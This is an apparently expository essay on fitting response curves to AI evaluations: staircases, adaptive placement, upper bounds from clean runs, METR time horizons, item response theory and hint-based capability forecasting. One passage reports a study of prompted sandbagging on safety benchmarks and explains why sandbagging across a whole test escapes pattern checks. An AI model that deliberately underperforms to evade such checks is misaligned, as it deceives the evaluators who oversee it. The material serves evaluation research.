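The textbook way to judge whether a deviance is large is to compare it with a chi-square distribution, but Wichmann and Hill found this unreliable for experiments of ordinary size. In one simulation with six levels and 50 trials at each, the chi-square test missed 60% of the data sets it should have rejected. In another, with two trials at each of 60 levels, it rejected 31% of data sets when it should have rejected 5%. They recommend simulating at least 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve and checking where the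 real deviance falls among the simulated ones.

A curve can fit well overall and still have systematic errors. Wichmann and Hill fitted a Weibull curve to data from a visual experiment with ten levels, and the deviance was close to the middle of the simulated values. However, points tended to lie above the curve where it predicted low success and below it where it predicted high success. The correlation between the errors and the predicted success rate was −0.61, which was strong enough to reject the Weibull. Correlating the errors with the order of the trials can also reveal learning. A language model that starts each run afresh can't learn between runs, but this test would detect a developer's update to the model or scaffold partway through an evaluation. A suspiciously small deviance may mean that somebody has removed inconvenient points.

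### Choosing the levels in advance

The simplest plan is to choose several levels beforehand and run each the same number of times, as in the table above. Psychophysicists call this the method of constant stimuli. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the levels should span 10% to 90% success. This spread lets the experimenter check the shape of the curve. But the experimenter has to know roughly where the threshold is, which often takes a preliminary experiment. Many trials will also be at levels far from the threshold.

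The best levels to test depend on whether the goal is to estimate the threshold, the slope, or both. Levitt calculated them for a cumulative normal curve. Trials at the threshold give the most precise estimate of the threshold but almost no information about the slope. Levels with about 6% and 94% success are best for estimating the slope. Levels with 16% and 84% success are a good compromise, since a trial there gives about 70% of the maximum information about each.

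Such a plan gives little attention to either end of the curve, so the guess and lapse rates need extra runs at the extremes.

### Staircases

In a staircase, each result determines the next level. The simplest version makes the task harder after a success and easier after a failure, so the level settles around the point where success and failure are equally likely. That point is a poor target for tests with a high guess rate. On a test with two options, a model that knows nothing succeeds half the time by guessing, so the staircase would not settle at any particular level.

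A common alternative makes the task harder only after two successes in a row, and easier after any failure. If the chance of success at the current level is *p*, the chance of two successes in a row is *p*². The other possible sequences are an immediate failure, with probability 1 − *p*, and a success followed by a failure, with probability *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*². The staircase has no tendency to move either way when the two probabilities are equal:

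*p*² = 1 − *p*², so *p*² = 1/2 and *p* = 0.707.

The staircase therefore settles around the level with 70.7% success. Requiring three successes moves the target to the cube root of one half, or 79.4%, and requiring four moves it to 84.1%. In the worked example, the model reaches 50% success with half the solution and 70.7% with about 0.57 of it, so two evaluators using different targets could test the same model correctly and report different thresholds.

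Levitt recommends continuing until the staircase has changed direction at least six or eight times, then averaging the levels at which it turned. The first steps should be large. Doubling the ideal step size loses about a quarter of the efficiency, while halving it loses nearly all of it, since the staircase may still be moving toward the threshold when the test ends. Levitt also suggests running two staircases at once and switching between them at random, so that people can't anticipate the next level.

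Two staircases can also give a rough estimate of the slope. One settles at a 70.7% success rate, and its mirror image, which makes the task easier only after two failures in a row, settles at 29.3%. The closer together their difficulty levels are, the steeper the curve. When Levitt tried this on five listeners who judged whether a sound came from the left or right, targets of 84.1% and 15.9% gave about 30% less error variance for the same number of trials, as the theory predicts. A single staircase estimates the slope poorly, and Kuss and colleagues advise against using one to reconstruct the whole curve. Its estimates of guesses and lapses are the weakest because so few of its trials are at the extremes.

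Staircases suit people, who can answer only one question at a time. An AI evaluator can start a thousand runs at once, but in a staircase each run has to wait for the one before it. For cheap tasks such as competition mathematics, fixed levels will usually be faster and more informative. A staircase is easier to justify when a single run costs several thousand dollars, as on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Forty runs there would cost between $120,000 and $200,000, and fixed levels could waste half of them far from the threshold.

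### Bayesian placement

Bayesian methods use all the earlier results to choose the next level, while a staircase uses only the last one or two. The best known is QUEST. In King-Smith et al.'s (1994) description, the computer finds the most likely threshold after each trial and tests at that level next. The final estimate is the most likely threshold after the last trial.

QUEST estimates only the threshold, so the experimenter has to supply the slope, guess rate and lapse rate. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth perception, explains that experimenters often fix the slope because estimating it takes many more trials, but a wrong value can bias the threshold. In its simulations of 30-trial tests, assuming too steep a curve raised the estimated threshold with two response options and lowered it with four. Researchers have measured slopes for human vision for decades,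 but nobody has comparable figures for hints in hazardous tasks, so an evaluator who used QUEST there would be guessing at the slope.

The Psi method estimates the threshold and slope together. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two on a grid, and tests the level whose result is expected to most reduce uncertainty about both. The version in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, or 948 candidate curves. It also fixed the lapse rate at zero, which is safe for a simulated observer who never lapses but risky for a real one. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, Psi-marginal relaxes this by letting the experimenter declare any of the four parameters to be of interest, fixed, or a nuisance, which the method estimates only as far as doing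 so helps it estimate the parameters of interest.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a neural network both to choose the next level and to estimate the parameters. They trained it on simulated experiments, rewarding it whenever a new result improved its estimate. The experimenter can specify which parameters matter. For the threshold and slope, ALINE did about as well as Psi-marginal and QUEST+, an extension of QUEST that estimates all four parameters. For the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and Psi-marginal both did much better than QUEST+, which used most of its trials on the parameters that are easier to estimate. ALINE was also ten times faster.

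The levels ALINE chose match Levitt's theory. When the target was the threshold and slope, it tested near the estimated threshold. When the target was the guess and lapse rates, it tested at the extremes, where a mistake is more likely to come from a lapse than from a lack of ability. Calculation speed matters little in AI testing, since a run takes far longer than choosing its level. Huang and colleagues warn that the network needs retraining if the starting assumptions change, and that its performance may degrade on data unlike its training data. Language models could easily produce such data.

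| Method | Rule for the next level | Estimates well | Estimates badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels | Chosen in advance | The whole curve, if the levels cover it | The threshold, if the range is wrong |
| Staircase | Last one to four results | One point on the curve | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate |
| QUEST | Most likely threshold so far | Threshold | Everything else, which the evaluator must supply |
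| Psi | Largest expected gain in information | Threshold and slope | Guess and lapse rates |
| Psi-marginal and ALINE | Largest expected gain about chosen parameters | The chosen parameters | The others |

### What it means when a behavior never occurs

Evaluators often report that a behavior stopped at some level, such as when they removed the last hint or weakened the pressure on the model, but they have observed only that it did not occur in a certain number of runs.

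If a behavior has a probability *q* on each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs with no occurrence | 95% upper bound on the rate |
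|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that misbehaves almost half the time. Three hundred clean runs are much stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 incidents in a million uses. A report should state the upper bound on the rate, the confidence level and the number of runs, as in "the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, based on 300 runs," rather than "the behavior stopped."

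Small samples can also create the appearance of a sharp threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves in three of five runs at one level and in none of five at the next. If the true rate were the same at both levels, three incidents in ten runs would all fall at the first level one time in twelve. An evaluator who tests eight or ten levels this way should expect some sudden drops to zero that are due to chance.

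The same arithmetic applies to lapses. Ten perfect runs at the easiest level are consistent with a lapse rate as high as 26%, and showing that the rate is below 3% takes about 100 perfect runs.

The choice of *F* heavily affects the result if evaluators try to avoid these numbers by fitting a curve where the behavior is common and reading off its value where the behavior is rare. In the worked example, the best logistic curve predicts success without any hint in about 0.2% of runs. A cumulative normal curve can stay within one percentage point of it at every level but predict about 0.015%, a fourteenth as much. Forty runs could not distinguish the two. Kuss and colleagues say that the choice of *F* hardly affects the threshold, but this does not hold for the tail.

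### Assumptions that AI tests may break

All of these methods treat the level as a position on a single scale, but hints may not form one. The first hint might reveal where a vulnerability is and the second how to exploit it, and a model could need only one of them. Pooling different problems causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the problems once it sees a fraction 0.3 of the solution, and the other half only at 0.7. The pooled success rate is 50% everywhere in between, so the threshold could be any level from 0.3 to 0.7. A smooth curve fitted to the pooled results would put the threshold at 0.5, where no individual problem changes from unsolved to solved, and its gentle slope would reflect the mixture of problems, not the model's behavior on any of them. Fitting each problem separately avoids this but takes many more runs.

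A single curve may also combine several processes. *Dos and donts of psychophysical methods for interpretability of psychometric functions* explains that results in human experiments depend on what people sense, how they decide and how they respond, and a shift in the curve could come from any of the three. Similarly, a language model's success on a hazardous task depends on its ability, its willingness to help and the judge's standards, so training a model to refuse more often may raise its measured threshold without removing any of the capability.

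Levitt considers only one assumption essential for staircases, that success rises with the level, and van Adrichem and colleagues require the same of hints. This holds for most hearing experiments, since louder tones are easier to hear. But a detailed hint about a cyberattack could make a request look more dangerous and trigger a refusal, and stronger pressure to misbehave could make a model more cautious. In either case, a staircase that raises the level after a failure would move further from success. Testing fixed levels across the whole range would at least show where success drops.

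Finally, the calculations assume independent runs. Runs on the same problem share its difficulties, as they do in METR's curve fits, even when nothing carries over from one run to the next. If an evaluator runs ten scenarios 30 times each and sees no misbehavior, the table above gives an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for the average rate across those ten scenarios. The bound for new scenarios can be much higher. If some scenarios always trigger the behavior and the rest never do, the 300 runs amount to ten observations, and up to 26% of scenarios could trigger it.

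Schütt and colleagues offer a partial remedy for less extreme cases. They compare the scatter of the results around the curve with the scatter expected from independent trials. If the variance is four times the expected amount, the error bars should be about twice their usual width. Their beta-binomial model lets the success rate vary from block to block and estimates the extra variance along with the curve. In an AI test, this method would help most if each block used a different problem, because results from one problem repeated at every level can't be used to estimate how much problems differ.

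## Curves over task difficulty: time horizons and item response models

The most widely quoted response curve in AI evaluation uses human working time as its level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that a model solves with a stated probability, usually 50%. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so success falls as the level rises, and a higher threshold means a more capable model. The time measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

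### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours. Software scores every attempt, and the researchers convert numeric scores to pass or fail using a cutoff at roughly human performance.

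METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's level is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no human times, METR used researchers' estimates.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

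*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. This is the logistic curve from the previous section with the logarithm of time as its level, the direction reversed, and the guess and lapse rates fixed at zero. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is *h*. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

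A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may solve some of them every time and others never. METR examined GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the curve's gentle slope therefore comes from pooling different tasks.

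### Why a better record lowered Opus 4.6's horizon

In March 2026, METR published a research note on how much time horizons depend on statistical choices. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

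Lapses explain the paradox. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and these failures flattened its curve, as a single blink did for Wichmann and Hill's observer. Calculated from the reported horizons, the original curve predicts failure on about 2% of one-minute tasks, while the steeper curve fitted to the altered data predicts failure on about 0.2%. The two curves cross at tasks of roughly six hours, where both predict about 60% success. The flatter curve is higher on longer tasks and lower on shorter ones, so the failures on easy tasks raised the model's headline 50% horizon and lowered its 80% horizon.

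The alteration substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Weaker models fail many of the longer tasks, and those failures determine the right-hand side of their curves. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the test, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the right-hand side of its curve. An earlier mistake had a similar effect. METR's software had penalized steep slopes, and when METR removed the penalty that month, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

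One remedy is a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. This is a lapse rate of 0.5%, which METR based loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. The ceiling lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11 hours. METR also tried curves with thicker tails, which predict more failures on easy tasks, and methods that assume no particular formula. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

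The fit that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. But a shared slope makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so this fit can't be used to identify a model that is unusually reliable or one that sometimes succeeds on tasks far beyond its usual range.

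### Errors in the human times

The difficulty levels are uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded task times are probably the most overestimated, for the same reason that the highest scorers on a test tend to have been lucky. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

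METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The first column of horizons is partly calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Curve | 50% horizon | After correction for noisy times |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min |
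| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | About 11 h | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | About 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | About 11 h | 6 h 49 min |

The correction brings the four methods' estimates close together, which is some evidence that the true figure is nearer 7 or 8 hours. However, METR could not rule out any correction from 0% to 60%, because the method extrapolates beyond its data.

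The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change came from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, already account for chance variation in which tasks are in the test.

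The choice of people affects the unit of measurement, as it does for odor panels. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The average human time also leaves out everyone who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so it doesn't affect the trend. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon, but a policy threshold set in hours depends on single horizons.

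### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. It replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, that converts human time into difficulty. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

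Nguyen and Fithian's fuller analysis uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that jointly estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions. Each task gets its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its length predicts, and related tasks share part of that deviation. They compared their fits with the shared-slope logistic curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their fits were more accurate on all 12 measures, though often only slightly. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same curves.

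The analysis also gives each model an ability score without reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space models well by ability, but its labels in minutes are misleading in the flat region. A developer who set a policy threshold at a 30-minute horizon and a warning level at 3 minutes would have had a much smaller safety buffer than the tenfold gap suggests. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not rise steadily beyond the current range, so another flat region could appear among tasks that take several weeks.

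### Repeated runs that add little information

If a model had a 50% chance of success on a task and its runs were independent, eight runs would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated from the success rates predicted by the shared-slope curve that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should be unanimous, but 83% were.

Human time is an incomplete description of what makes a task hard for a particular model. If a model happens to know a software library, it may succeed every time, and another model with the same overall ability may fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian handle this with a beta-binomial model, as Schütt and colleagues do, but let the success probability vary between pairings of a model and a task. A parameter *ρ*, which they estimate from the data, gives the correlation between two runs of the same pair. The variance of the average of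 *n* runs is then the same as for

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, the value METR assumed in one of its alternative fits, eight runs carry as much information as 4.7 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much as 1.8, and no number of repeats could be worth more than 2.

An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually use more tasks and repeat each one fewer times. METR's error bars already reflect part of the problem, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then runs. Resampling only the runs would make the error bars much too narrow.

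### When models outgrow the hardest tasks

Estimating a 50% point beyond the hardest tasks in the test requires extrapolating the curve. If a model passed every task, the fit of a logistic curve would keep improving as the estimated horizon increased, so the best estimate would be infinite. The same problem arose with the odor panelist who was right at all six dilutions.

To keep its test ahead of improving models, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human completion times, and the rest relied on estimates. The change in tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, as GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

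The improvement didn't last. By February, METR considered even the larger test nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed most of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

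METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, 2026. In the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

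Harder tasks often lack a clear right answer, which makes them harder to score as well as to time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. A model may handle a week of programming and fail at a much shorter task that needs judgment, so a single horizon in hours can't represent its ability on both.

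Performance at work may also differ from performance on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare different kinds of tasks and include the error of the extrapolation, so they are weak evidence about METR's own measurements. But they are a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to AI.

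### Learning difficulty from the answers

Human time gives the scale a meaningful unit, but it requires thousands of hours of paid work and predicts difficulty imperfectly. Standard item response theory needs no outside measure of difficulty, because it works out which questions are hard from who answers them correctly. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

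where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The difficulty is itself a threshold: a model whose ability equals *b* passes the item half the time.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response models to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items and 192 AI models. It counted whatever response a benchmark rewards as a pass, such as refusing a harmful request, so "ability" here largely means a propensity. Each AI model answered each item once. On nearly every benchmark, adding parameters for guesses and lapses improved the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. However, 192 answers per item are too few to estimate the ends of each item's curve precisely, so this result doesn't rule out lapses.

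A single scale could not describe safety. One underlying factor accounted for only 47% of the variation between models, while three accounted for 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order. Whether a model met a threshold on an average safety score would therefore depend heavily on how many benchmarks of each kind were averaged.

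The method also lets a test use fewer items. An item's information about ability is *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information at that point and only 0.19 when the chance is 95%. Computerized adaptive testing uses this formula to pick the most informative item at the current estimate of ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. It works like the Bayesian methods for placing levels, but it selects questions from a bank instead of adjusting a stimulus.

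On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and cost 97% to 99% less to run than the full benchmark. The advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found similar savings on six benchmarks, including one on help with biological weapons, but only where items differed widely in discrimination.

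Unusual answer patterns can also expose sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some items. When the instruction covered only some items, a check for unusual patterns caught at least 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. When it covered the whole test, the check caught only 35%, because the model looked like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability score caught 84% of these cases. A model trained to deceive evaluators might be much harder to catch than one following a prompt.

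The main weakness of item response theory for hazardous capabilities is that it needs some models to pass an item and others to fail it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all the models gave the same result, since such items can't distinguish between models. In a test of a capability that no model yet has, this step would delete the hardest items, which a dangerous new model would be the first to pass. Evaluators should keep those items in reserve and run them on every new model.

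### Which success rate suits a hazard

Psychologists favor the 50% point because they can estimate it precisely, which has no bearing on how much harm a model can do. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular proposes using a preset success rate, such as 10%, instead. It groups evaluations by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and defines a model's capability as the difficulty where the curve crosses the preset rate.

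The choice makes a large difference when the curve is shallow. The table gives the horizons of the model from the earlier example, which has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.86.

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 128 hours |
| 1% | About 2,080 hours |

A low success-rate threshold suits hazards where an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success. Someone searching for a way into a computer system may need only one working attack. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help if the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, although an attacker who can choose among many targets could still exploit such a model. Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks the model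 solved at least once, as well as its average success rate.

A high success rate matters more when a failure would alert defenders or destroy scarce materials. A covert operation with 20 steps, each of which must work the first time, succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable and about 1% of the time if each is 80% reliable. But if the harm would be catastrophic, a developer shouldn't wait for a model to become highly reliable before adding strong safeguards, since a one-in-ten chance of a mass-casualty attack is reason enough for them.

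Both ends of the curve are hard to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. At the other end, the 10% horizon in the table lies far beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's 2025 tasks. A Cauchy curve, one of the thick-tailed alternatives METR tried, through the same 50% and 80% points puts the 10% horizon at 366 hours instead of 128. Irregular's approach therefore requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail nine times in ten, and many runs on them, because five successes in 50 independent runs are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 22%.

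Low rates are also more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5.3% will appear to reach 10%. At a true rate of 50%, the same error rate would add only 2.5 percentage points.

Irregular ties capability levels to threat models, in which an attack may need several capabilities at once. The success rate must then suit the whole attack. If an attack has three stages and the model has an independent 10% chance at each, it completes all three in an average of one attempt per thousand, unless the attacker can save progress and retry each stage separately.

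## Experiments that vary the hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues designed their graded hints to forecast the scores of models that nobody has trained yet. Developers usually forecast by training several small models and extending the trend, called a scaling law, to a larger one. On a hard benchmark, the small models all score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. Hints raise the scores above zero and reveal differences between the models. Evaluators of new hazardous capabilities face the same problem of near-zero scores.

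### Truncation, masking and logit mixing

In truncation, described above, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution. In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with randomly chosen words replaced by a placeholder, and a level of 0.3 leaves 30% of the words readable. Both methods use the same eleven levels.

Logit mixing leaves the prompt alone and changes how the model picks its words. A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In logit mixing, a stronger model (the teacher) scores the same candidates, and software adds the two scores:

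combined score = model's score + *H* × teacher's score.

At a level *H* of 0, the model works alone. As *H* rises, the teacher increasingly determines each word. Most of these experiments used levels from 0 to 16 and a teacher that had the full solution in its prompt.

The experiments mainly tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These models share a training recipe but differ in training computation, which ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. The experiments also tested 22 Qwen and Gemma models on competition mathematics or Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge.

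An S-shaped curve fitted every model's results well if both of its ends were free to vary, but the curve's shape differed for each type of hint.

| Hint | What the evaluator needs | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A worked solution | Nearly flat until most of the solution is visible, then rising |
| Masking | A worked solution | Rising steadily across the whole range |
| Logit mixing | A stronger model with the same vocabulary, and access to both models' logits | Rising to the teacher's own success rate |

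Masking and truncation thresholds are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and problems. Evenly spaced levels are also inefficient for truncation. If results change little below 0.7, an evaluator should put most of the runs above that point.

### Trading hints for training

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to all the models in a family and all the hint levels at once:

*p* = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*)/(1 + e^(−(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃)))).

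Here *p* is the success rate, *H* is the hint level, and *C* is the base-10 logarithm of the model's training compute or parameter count. *L* and *A* are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and *F* is a floor that keeps success constant until the model is large enough for the curve to rise above it.

Because *C* and *H* are added together, one unit of *H* has the same effect as *β*₂/*β*₁ units of *C*. If *β*₁ is 2 and *β*₂ is 8, for example, showing the model another quarter of the solution raises success as much as training it with ten times the computation. A model that needs half the solution to reach some success rate would then need about a hundred times as much training computation to reach it without a hint. This multiple would be a useful way to express a safety buffer, though only for models with the same training recipe.

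The single formula has six parameters, and its predictions missed the measured success rates by an average of 3.1 percentage points for masking and 3.3 for truncation. Fitting every model and hint level separately reduced the errors to 1.8 and 1.6 points but required 42 to 102 parameters.

Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the success rates of the larger models in a family by fitting the formula to the smaller ones and setting *H* to zero. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models' scores without hints. In one case, the ordinary method used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. In that case, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 points. With logit mixing, a forecast based on Delphi models trained on at most 10^20 operations came within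 3 points of the 25.9% scored by a model with a thousand times as much training. The ordinary method missed by 13 points.

Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled. On the Delphi models, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high whenever the target had more than ten times the computation of the largest model in the fit. These errors might not cancel for another capability. The logit-mixing forecasts also depended on training several copies of most Delphi models from different random starting points. With one copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

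### Hints that models cannot use

Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations solved at most 12% of the GSM8K problems when given truncated solutions as hints, even when only the final answer was missing. No hint level gives these models a 50% success rate, so they have no 50% threshold. They may fail because they lack the mathematical ability to finish the problem or because they can't follow a long solution in a prompt. If a weak model fails a hazardous task at every hint level, an evaluator can't tell from the curve alone whether it lacks the ability to do the task or can't follow the hints.

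Logit mixing does not require a model to read a hint, but the same nominal level can be a stronger hint for a weaker model. On competition mathematics, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate levels. The smaller models had less pronounced preferences between words, so the same addition from the teacher changed more of their choices. At a level of 1, when the teacher's first choice differed from the model's, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% of the time with one fourteen times its size. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match the spread of each model's own scores largely removed the problem, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the failure and tested it only on competition mathematics.

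Some hints raise the score without revealing anything about the model. Suppose the software gives the model the correct answer with probability *H* and otherwise lets it try unaided. If the model's unaided success rate is *a*, its success rate with hints is *H* + (1 − *H*)*a*. Every model with an unaided rate of zero then has the same straight line, which reaches 50% success at *H* = 0.5. The line is smooth and has a precise threshold, but it can't distinguish a model that is close to success from one that is far from it.

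A partial solution that states the answer would have much the same defect. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched their reworded solutions for leaks and found that only 4 of 600 competition solutions and 2 of 1,760 Humanity's Last Exam solutions still gave the answer away. Leaks are easy to find when the answer is a number, but they would be much harder to find when it is a laboratory protocol, because a single reagent or temperature might be the crucial detail.

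### Ranking models that almost always fail

Hints can also help show which of several weak models is the strongest. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of competition problems, and established their true ranking with 4,096 unaided runs per problem. They did the same with seven models that solved between 1.7% and 3.0% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, using 1,024 runs per question. They then tested how well much smaller samples reproduced these rankings.

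The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. One hinted run per problem, with different hint levels on different problems, gave a τ 0.33 higher than one unaided run on the competition problems and 0.27 higher on the exam. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a gain of 0.33 means three or four more pairs in the right order. Unaided testing needed five or six runs per problem to do as well.

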